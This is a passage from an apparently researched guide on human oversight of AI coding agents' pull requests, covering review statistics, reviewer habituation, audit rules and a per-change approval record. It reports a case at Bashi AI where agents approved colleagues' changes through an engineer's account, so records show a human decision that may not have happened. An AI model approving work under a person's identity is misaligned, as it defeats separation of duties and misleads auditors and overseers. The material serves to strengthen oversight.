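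A good record also stops applying when the agent changes, because a new model, new instructions or a new part of the repository can raise the fault rate. At 120 changes a week, a run of 5,000 takes almost ten months, and the company will probably have replaced the model by then. After each replacement, the company can return to observe-only mode until the new version has its own clean run, which takes only a few days for text corrections.

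## What human reviewers should check and what they miss

Human review of a risky change is useful only if the reviewer finds faults that the automated checks missed. There is little direct evidence of how often that happens, and even the figures on how many agent changes people review seem to conflict.

### How many changes get a human reviewer

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 public GitHub projects up to February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. But Amplifying's *Autonomy*, part of an index that tracks coding agents on GitHub, found no human reviewer on 54.5% of 268 agent pull requests merged between 16 July and 14 August 2026.

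The two counts use different definitions of a reviewer. Suppose a programmer at the shop has an agent build the address form, opens the pull request under her own name, comments on it and merges it. Agarwal and colleagues would count it as reviewed, because a person took part in the discussion. Amplifying would count it as unreviewed, because under its *Methodology* a reviewer must be a person other than the author.

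Agarwal and colleagues also averaged the shares across projects for the whole period, according to who took part:

| Who reviewed the merged change | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer who started the agent doesn't count as a reviewer, 74.6% of the agents' changes had no human reviewer, which is more than Amplifying's 54.5%. So the two sources don't show that review collapsed between February and August. The averages in the table are higher than 12% because they include the early months and weight a tiny project the same as a busy one.

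Amplifying's figure is also less stable. The main sample has only 268 pull requests, with at most 120 per agent, and chance alone could shift the result by about six percentage points either way. In an earlier sample of 230 from May and June, reported in Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, 44.3% had no human reviewer. The result also depends on the mix of agents, because people reviewed 79.5% of Copilot's changes in the summer sample but only 32% of Codex's.

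*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests from 2025 had no review of any kind, and that a person took part in reviewing only 16%. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, however, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's, so projects that use agents heavily may review less of everything. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work in those mixed projects were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's work.

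Most agent changes in these public projects therefore seem to have at most one human reader, the person who asked for them. That person knows what the change is for, but will probably miss an error caused by a mistake in the request. The records also don't show how closely anyone read the code, because they omit programmers who study it without commenting and can count someone who only writes "thanks" as a reviewer.

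### What reviewers find in agents' code

Reviewers get a lot of code changed before it is merged. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that about 45% of merged Claude Code pull requests needed further changes before merging, especially bug fixes, documentation and adjustments to the project's standards.

According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), over 95% of AI reviewers' comments concern code improvements or defects, while human reviewers also discuss testing, ask what the code means and share knowledge. Developers adopted 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions and 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions. The gap may partly reflect whose advice developers prefer, so it doesn't directly measure which suggestions were right.

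Human reviewers can contribute knowledge of the rest of the project. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change, probably an undercount. If the project already has a function that checks postcodes and the agent writes a second one, every test may pass. But when a programmer later fixes an error in the first function, the same error stays in the copy.

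Reviewers seem to be much weaker at finding faults in how a program behaves than at finding code that is hard to maintain. Farrag summarises older research on human-written code in which most of the defects reviewers found made the code harder to understand or change but did not affect what it did. METR's experiment with maintainers showed that reviewers' verdicts also vary a lot.

Clean-looking code may make this worse. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that agents' code is easy to approve and cites research that found it more redundant than people's code. Farrag notes that this research covered a single Python project, where reviewers also reacted more neutrally or positively to agents' contributions than to people's. The danger is plausible, but one project can't show how common it is.

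None of these studies reports what share of an agent's faults a human reviewer catches, so the one-half used in the earlier calculations could be far too high or too low.

### Size, workload and habit

The older studies that Farrag summarises suggest that large changes get worse reviews. The share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files, and rises over a reviewer's first year. Other studies link reviewers' workload and experience to the quality of their reviews, and find more defects after release where many reviewers lacked expertise in that part of the program. These findings are correlations from before coding agents. For agents' pull requests, Nachuma and Zibran found that larger changes were less likely to merge, after allowing for which agent wrote them and whether anyone reviewed them. Reviewers could have found more faults in the larger changes, or given up on them.

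Review time is harder to study because GitHub records how long a pull request stays open but not how long anyone spends reading it. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the median time from opening an agent pull request to merging it rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026. Reviewers might be reading more, or pull requests might just be waiting longer in a queue.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that reviewers become careless with experience. They compared earlier and later reviews in a set of 11,429 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between each reviewer's first reviews and their latest. The typical pull request didn't get smaller. Approvals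 of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved during 2025, it would be reasonable for reviewers to approve more of their changes with fewer comments. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found rising approvals but not the predicted shift to lower-effort comments. The evidence that reviewers have become careless is therefore weaker than the approval figures suggest. These results are also compatible with the falling share of unreviewed changes, since more changes can get a reviewer while each reviewer approves a larger share of them.

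Experiments provide better evidence of over-reliance, although they didn't test people reading agents' pull requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they already viewed AI favourably. Reading someone else's code takes much more effort than accepting it, so a similar effect seems likely in code review.

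In a controlled study cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), giving expert developers an AI-written review increased the number of minor issues they found, but not the number of severe ones. It also didn't save them time or make them more confident. The AI's comments drew their attention to the places it had flagged, so reviewers should probably look for serious faults before reading those comments.

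### Amazon's rule on senior approval

In March 2026, after the outages described earlier, Amazon reportedly made senior engineers responsible for this kind of checking. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relies on the Financial Times, says that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. Amazon already had code review, but no separate requirement for AI-assisted work.

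The reported reason comes from an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or customers. The briefing linked the incidents to AI-assisted changes and listed new uses of AI that didn't yet have good safeguards as one of the causes. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote in an e-mail to staff that the site's availability had "not been good recently".

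Amazon issued its own communication to correct the press coverage, according to Strategize Your Career's *Scaling Software Engineering with AI*, a newsletter by an Amazon engineer writing in a personal capacity. The leaked briefing is therefore uncertain evidence of what caused the outages and how far the rule extends. The Decoder's account also includes no results from the rule. To judge the rule's effect, Amazon would have to compare incidents per change and waiting times before and after March, and account for any other safeguards it introduced at the same time.

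There is a reasonable case for such a rule. An experienced engineer is more likely to know which other systems a change could break, and the rule adds a second reviewer to agent changes that might otherwise have only one. It also gives junior engineers someone to ask before they merge code they don't fully understand.

The main objection is that senior engineers' time doesn't grow with the agents' output. In the newsletter's scenario, engineers go from one change a day to five. Suppose a team has eight junior and mid-level engineers and two senior ones, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. At one change per engineer, the senior engineers together need two hours a day for review. At five, they need ten. If each can spare three hours a day, they can review 24 of the 40 changes, and the queue grows by 80 changes every working week. They could keep up by spending nine minutes on each change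 instead of 15, but the reviews would be more superficial.

The newsletter's author argues for automated tests, gradual releases and automatic rollbacks instead, because long manual checklists once gave their own team a false sense of security. But the team kept human code review, so its experience supports automating releases more than it supports abandoning review.

Requiring a senior engineer's approval only for changes that affect payments, logins or stored data would avoid most of the queue. If a fifth of the changes do, approving them takes two hours a day in the example. This rule works even when nobody has declared that AI helped write a change. It would also make sense to choose a reviewer who knows the affected code, since the older research links defects to unfamiliarity with the code and a senior engineer from another team may be just as unfamiliar with it.

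### Reviewing an implemented design

A review of the shop's address form could follow the order below. The times are rough guesses for a small change. A designer can do the first three steps, and a programmer should do the last two.

Reviewers should read the specification before the code or the agent's description of it, and write down what the change should affect. This takes about three minutes and gives them something to compare the code with. A reviewer who starts with the code can easily check only whether it makes sense by itself. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' collection of articles and forum threads writes that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard".

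The reviewer then runs the result for about five minutes. She puts an item in the basket, reaches the form as a customer would, saves an address and completes the order. She also checks that the order shows the address she entered, because a page can display a confirmation without saving anything.

Next, the reviewer should try the states the picture doesn't show, which may take ten minutes. She could enter an address in Hong Kong, which has no postcodes, or a surname with an apostrophe. She could press the browser's Back button after saving, or let her login expire halfway through the form. If the specification doesn't cover one of these cases, someone has to decide what should happen and add a criterion, rather than accept whatever the agent chose.

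After that, a programmer compares the list of changed files with the approved plan and asks why each file outside the plan was changed. Suppose the agent gives errors on the address form a red border by altering the text field that all the shop's pages share. The address form looks right, but the login and search pages have changed too. Edits to tests, new outside packages and changed settings deserve particular suspicion. The programmer also searches the project for existing code that does the same job as the agent's new code.

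The programmer should read every line that handles data, money or access, however long that takes. For example, when a change handles delivery addresses, the programmer should follow an address from the browser to the database and ask at each point what a dishonest customer could send instead. If the request contains the ID of the address to update, the server must check that this address belongs to the signed-in customer. Otherwise, anyone could change the ID and redirect a stranger's parcels. The programmer should find the line that performs this check, even if the agent says it exists, and send the change back if they can't find it.

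An organisation can also check whether its reviewers remain attentive. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect changes from long runs of approvals. A more direct test is to put a known fault into an occasional pull request that is blocked from merging, and see whether the reviewer finds it.

### When a change is too large to review

A change is too large if the reviewer runs out of time before they can explain what each changed file does and why. A limit on files or lines is useful as an automatic warning, but it can't replace this test, because 1,000 lines of renamed labels may be easier to read than 50 lines of payment code.

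The reviewer should then refuse the change and have the agent split it. The shop's address form could become three pull requests: one that adds the new database fields, one that saves addresses in them, and one that adds the form with its switch off. Each has its own acceptance criteria and must pass the checks without the later pull requests. Renaming and reformatting belong in a separate pull request, because a reviewer can easily miss one altered condition among hundreds of identical edits. Someone also has to try the complete form at the end, because parts that are correct on their own may not work together.

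Splitting a large change lets the reviewer spread the reading over several sessions and stop the work early if the first part is wrong, though it doesn't reduce the total reading. If the agent has written thousands of lines from a misunderstood request, it's usually less work to discard them and start again from a smaller specification.

Some changes can't be split, such as an upgrade that affects every file at once. For these, people can divide up the high-risk files and read them completely, read a random sample of the rest, and release the change gradually, but the unread part still counts as unsupervised.

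### Must a person always decide?

Few people want to abolish human review altogether, and the serious disagreement is about routine changes. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) examined 44 documents that took a position on pull requests and found only one that advocated eliminating both pull requests and human review.

People who want a human to make every merge decision can point out that nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes are routine. If a classifier mistakes a dangerous change for a routine one, the person who might have noticed the danger never sees it. A human reviewer can also question whether the request was sensible, while an AI reviewer given the same specification as the code's author may misunderstand it in the same way. Reviewing also teaches people how the program works. Many practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' collection worry that if nobody reads the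 code, nobody will be able to repair it or review later changes well. Requiring a person to approve each change also means that someone is accountable for it.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that compulsory human review of agents' code is unworkable. Developers at large organisations already spend 10–15% of their working hours on reviews, and agents produce code faster than people can review it. Reviewers then approve whatever looks right and passes the tests, so the organisation spends their time without getting the assurance that review is meant to provide. Monperrus proposes that independent agents review most changes, with human approval kept for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

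The argument about attention is stronger than the one that agents can already replace reviewers. Monperrus offers no new data and relies partly on SWE-bench scores, although METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed those tests. The claim that human review provides no real assurance rests largely on a Microsoft study from before coding agents existed. But the case for human review has a similar weakness, because its supporters can't show how many serious faults people catch in agents' code. They also don't get the protection they want when someone approves code without reading it.

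The most useful missing number is the share of faults that human reviewers catch after every automated check has missed them. Suppose 2% of changes still contain a fault after those checks and a review costs $30. If reviewers catch half of those faults, reviewing every change pays for itself when the average fault costs more than $3,000. If they catch one in twenty, the average fault has to cost more than $30,000.

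To estimate the share of faults that reviewers find, an organisation could take 100 past faults that its checks missed and put them into copies of agents' changes. It would mix these with sound changes and give them to programmers who don't know which changes contain faults, assigning the length of each change and the time to read it at random. If the programmers found 50 of the 100 faults, the true share would probably be between 40% and 60%. The same test would show how quickly the share falls as changes get longer or reviewers have less time.

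A planted-fault test can't show how much harm review prevents in real use. The random comparison of reviewed and unread low-risk changes described earlier could, but it needs many changes. If 1% of the unread changes and 0.5% of the reviewed ones reached customers with a fault, a company would need about 4,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 120 low-risk changes a week, that would take about a year and a half, so several companies would probably have to pool their results.

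The same experiment could test the worry about lost understanding. The company would compare how long programmers took to repair faults in code that a colleague had read and in code that nobody had read. If repairs to unread code were much slower, reviewing routine changes could be worthwhile even if reviewers rarely found a fault. If repairs took the same time and customers met no more faults in unread code, the company would have little reason to have a person review every routine merge.

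## Recording who approved a change and meeting audit rules

A company may have to show who allowed a merge months after it happened. Auditors ask, customers ask before they share confidential documents, and the company itself needs to know who approved the change if it caused harm. Code-hosting platforms record which account approved a change, which used to be enough because an account normally stood for one person.

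### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that the person who writes a change is not the only one who approves it. The idea comes from accounting. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, explains in *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide* that no employee or group should be able to both cause and conceal errors or fraud in their normal work. For example, a dishonest programmer at a shop could add a line that sends refunds to her own card. If someone else has to approve the change, she succeeds only if that person helps her or misses the line. The rule is also meant to catch honest mistakes, which authors can easily overlook in their own work.

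An AI reviewer can help catch mistakes, but it protects against fraud only if the author can't control it. A programmer who can start one agent to write code for a fraudulent refund and another to approve it can commit the fraud alone. This would be harder if another team controlled the reviewing agent's instructions and account.

Platforms enforce separation of duties by comparing accounts. GitHub, for example, can require an approval from an account other than the one that opened the pull request. This check stops working once agents use people's accounts. If one programmer's agent writes a change and opens the pull request under her name, and a colleague's agent approves it under his, the platform shows that one person wrote the change and another approved it, even if neither of them has read it.

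### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

This happened regularly at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps lenders analyse borrowers' finances. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study by the company's technical lead, covers all 786 pull requests merged into its product between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji linked at least 657 of them to agents because they had a marker in the record or came from his own account, where agents opened nearly all pull requests.

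The company had three engineers and was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a service company protects its customers' data. To show that it controlled changes to its code, it chose to require a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's before each merge. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, and they used his GitHub account to open, approve and merge pull requests. When a colleague's pull request was ready, one of these agents reviewed it, confirmed that the tests had passed, and approved it from his account.

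In the final period, from 3 October, people and agents merged 263 pull requests (excluding routine bot updates) into the main branch, the shared code from which the company makes its releases. All 263 had a valid approval on record, but for 71 of them (27%) the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
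|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's, used by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Only Manji's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with a marker showing agent involvement | 57 |
| Only Manji's, used by an agent | An engineer's, without a marker | 14 |

Manji made some of the 71 approval decisions himself and had an agent pass them on, and he left others to the agent. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now establish who made any given decision. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes were in the running product, and he expects an auditor would assume he had approved them himself.

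The other 192 approvals may not all represent a full human review either. One engineer told Manji that agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews. The engineer then checks the agents' findings, decides whether to approve, and usually reads a good part of the code but not every line. A human still makes the decision, but an auditor might assume the approval reflects a closer reading.

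Even when a person reviews a change, the recorded approval may not match their decision. The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that a misleading figure be fixed, and wrote that condition in the approval text. The platform counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should request changes, and approve once the author has made them.

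### Checking approvals and tests against the merged version

Manji also checked whether the merge gate had worked, using GitHub's records instead of trusting the gate's settings. The check has three steps for each merge:

1. Identify the exact version of the code that the pull request contained when it merged.
2. Look for an approval of that version, given before the merge by an account other than the author's. An approval doesn't count if the reviewer later changed the verdict or the platform cancelled it.
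3. Find the latest run of the required test on that version that started before the merge. It must have finished before the merge too, and passed.

Recording the exact version approved matters because an author or an agent can add code after the approval. In the last three weeks of the study, edits cancelled earlier approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests. Most of these edits may have been harmless, since many only brought the pull request up to date with the main branch, but the earlier approvals didn't cover them. The order of events matters too, because a test that finishes after the merge can't have stopped faulty code from being merged.

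All 263 merges in the final period met both conditions. Elsewhere, some merges lacked this evidence because enforcement was off, didn't cover the branch, or relied on a script that misread the test results. A company can repeat the check with little effort, since checking all 786 merges took only about a thousand automated requests. But the check can't detect that an agent has taken a person's place, because it compares only accounts, versions and times.

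The study covers one small company, and its author, Manji, was studying his own work. He directed the agents, managed both engineers, chose which incidents to record, and used AI to help analyse the data and write the paper. The final period lasted only two weeks, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. We therefore can't infer from the 27% how common such approvals are elsewhere. The underlying problem is probably much more widespread, because any platform that identifies people by their accounts will record an agent's approval in the same way.

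### Making an approval mean that a person decided

The first remedy is to give agents their own accounts, which also limits the damage they can do. But GitHub can still count an agent's approval, so where the rule requires a person to approve, the merge gate should count only approvals from human code owners. Agents must also have no access to those owners' logins, or they could keep approving changes under the owners' names.

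However, if the agent opens the pull request under its own account, the programmer who started it could approve the change herself. The author and approver would be recorded as different accounts, even though only one person took part. GitHub prevents this for its own coding agent by not counting the requester's approval, according to Manji. A company using another agent needs a similar rule and has to record who started the agent to enforce it.

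### What four sets of rules require

Some audit rules require only a controlled process for making changes, although companies often assume that a second programmer must read every change. Even under these rules, an agent might not be allowed to give every approval.

| Rule | Applies to | Must a person review the code? | Must the reviewer be independent? | Guidance on approval by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
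| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Companies that offer a SOC 2 report to their customers | No, it requires a controlled process | Auditors generally expect it, but the criterion doesn't require it | None in the criterion |
| PCI DSS | Organisations that handle payment-card data | No, the review can be automated | Yes, if people do the review | Yes, but not binding |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies listed in the United States | The Act doesn't mention code review | The Act doesn't say, but auditors look for separate duties | None in the Act |
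| DO-178C | Aircraft software | A person or a suitable tool can do it | Yes, for the most critical software | None in the standard |

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for SOC 2 audits. Criterion CC8.1, as quoted in Kirkpatrick's *SOC 2 Academy* (2019), requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve its changes, among other steps. The AICPA also lists "points of focus", or matters to consider, under each criterion. According to Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*, one point under CC8.1 is that the company has a process for approving changes before implementing them. This point doesn't specify who or what approves them.

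Auditors expect some independence. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* interprets the points of focus revised in 2022 to mean that nobody should approve or test their own work. But AAFCPAs, another accounting firm, says a company can satisfy a criterion without addressing every point of focus.

Companies can also separate duties without having someone read every pull request. Sensiba's *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)* says at least two people should be involved in every code change, but its methods include approving each release instead of each pull request. A company could therefore let agents merge changes and have a person approve the release. This may satisfy an auditor, but someone who approves 300 changes at once probably knows little about any of them.

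Vercel says it stayed SOC 2 compliant while an agent approved low-risk changes. It argues that its records improved because each change now has a written risk assessment, whereas many previously had only an approval. A written assessment explains why a model classified a change as low-risk, but it isn't evidence that the code works.

A SOC 2 auditor also compares what a company does with its own description of its controls. If the company wrote that a second engineer approves every change, an agent's approval departs from that description, even though the criterion might have allowed automated approval. The company should therefore describe which changes an agent can approve. Manji plans to disclose his agents' approvals in this way.

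The shop's payment form may fall under the stricter rules of PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), which requires organisations to review their own software for security faults before release. The review can be manual, automated or both. A manual review needs at least two people besides the author. The reviewer must know secure coding, and a manager must also approve the change. Anyone formally responsible for releases can give this approval if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

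Even after an automated review, each change to a live system in scope needs a documented reason, a description of its effect on security, tests, a way to restore a secure state, and approval from an authorized person. Under the standard's guidance, approvers should be people who understand the change's impact.

PCI SSC's guidance on AI, *AI Principles*, says that AI systems shouldn't give management-level approvals because they can't accept responsibility. They can provide information for an approval decision and carry out the decision afterwards. They can also write, test and release software, but a person should oversee the process, which shouldn't be fully automated from creation to release.

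The guidance leaves some room for approving changes in groups. In its example, an AI system installs security updates, and the responsible person can approve each installation separately or give one general approval, depending on the risk. The example might also support letting a manager approve all spelling corrections in advance, but it concerns updates, not new code, so the shop should ask its PCI assessor before relying on it.

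The **Sarbanes-Oxley Act**, a US law of 2002, requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. It doesn't prescribe how to review code, so a company and its auditors have to decide which controls are enough. Software that calculates revenue clearly needs separation of duties, because one altered line could hide a loss. An employee who controls both the agent that writes the code and the agent that approves it could cause an error and conceal it. Separation of duties, as ISACA defines it, is meant to prevent this. Meta excludes code covered by the law from automatic merging.

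DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA, is the main standard for aircraft software. It sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could do. At the two most critical levels, someone other than the developer must verify that the code matches its detailed requirements. A tool can do this verification instead, but if nobody checks its output, the developer must qualify the tool by demonstrating that it does the job reliably. A language model would probably be hard to qualify, because it can give different answers about the same code.

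### The minimum record for each change

The same short record can serve all these purposes. It should include the version of the specification, the agent and model, the checks and their results, who approved the change, and who or what merged it. Each entry should refer to the exact version of the code. The record below is an invented example for the shop's payment form, with a few extra entries that PCI DSS requires.

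| Entry | Payment form |
|---|---|
| Change | Pull request 418, final version 7c1e9a2 |
| Reason and security impact | Customers can pay by card. The shop handles card details but stores at most the last four digits. |
| Specification | "Payment form", version 3, with ten acceptance criteria |
| Agent and model | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, under the account shop-agent, started by Lena Ortiz (designer) |
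| Checks | Build, types, 46 tests and security scan, all on version 7c1e9a2. All passed by 14:02 on 12 October. |
| AI review | GPT-6.1 Sol made two findings. The agent fixed one, and Priya Shah rejected the other because the database already prevents a second charge. |
| People who read the code | Priya Shah (programmer) and Tom Berg (owner of the payment code) read every changed line. |
| Who decided | Ana Ruiz (release manager) approved version 7c1e9a2 at 15:10, through a login that no agent can use. |
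| Who or what merged it | The account merge-bot at 15:14, after Ana Ruiz's approval |
| Way back | Turn off the switch "new-payment-form" |

The specification's version shows what the reviewers compared the code with, which matters if someone later adds a criterion. If the shop discovers that a model often mishandles repeated payments, it can search the records for that model's other changes. The merge and the decision have separate entries because, as at Bashi AI, a script may merge a change that a person approved or one that nobody approved.

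The record should also include what the reviewers did, such as "read every changed line" or "checked the AI reviewer's findings." Both statements are useful, but they give different assurance, and an approval alone could mean either.

If nobody has read a change, the record should show that. For a corrected spelling mistake, the entry under "Who decided" could be "No person. Approved automatically under tier 1 of the review policy, version 5, which Ana Ruiz approved on 1 October." Entering the programmer on duty would be misleading, since she made no decision about that change. Recording the policy version also lets the shop find every change that a faulty rule let through.

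The platform can fill in most entries automatically, but the person has to enter the decision through a login that agents can't use. Otherwise, an agent could write both the decision and the evidence for it. The records also have to last until the audit. Claude Code deletes its session transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji had none from the first eight weeks. GitHub showed him only the merge gate's current settings, so he had to reconstruct the earlier ones, partly from a log that agents had helped write. A company should therefore save the transcripts and every change to the gate's settings.

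It should also test whether the names on the approvals are true. Once a month, someone could pick ten approvals at random and ask the people named whether they made those decisions and what they read. If agents had submitted 27% of the approvals, the chance of picking at least one of those would be

1 − 0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.96

People may not remember a routine approval from three weeks ago, so it's worth comparing their answers with the agents' own logs.
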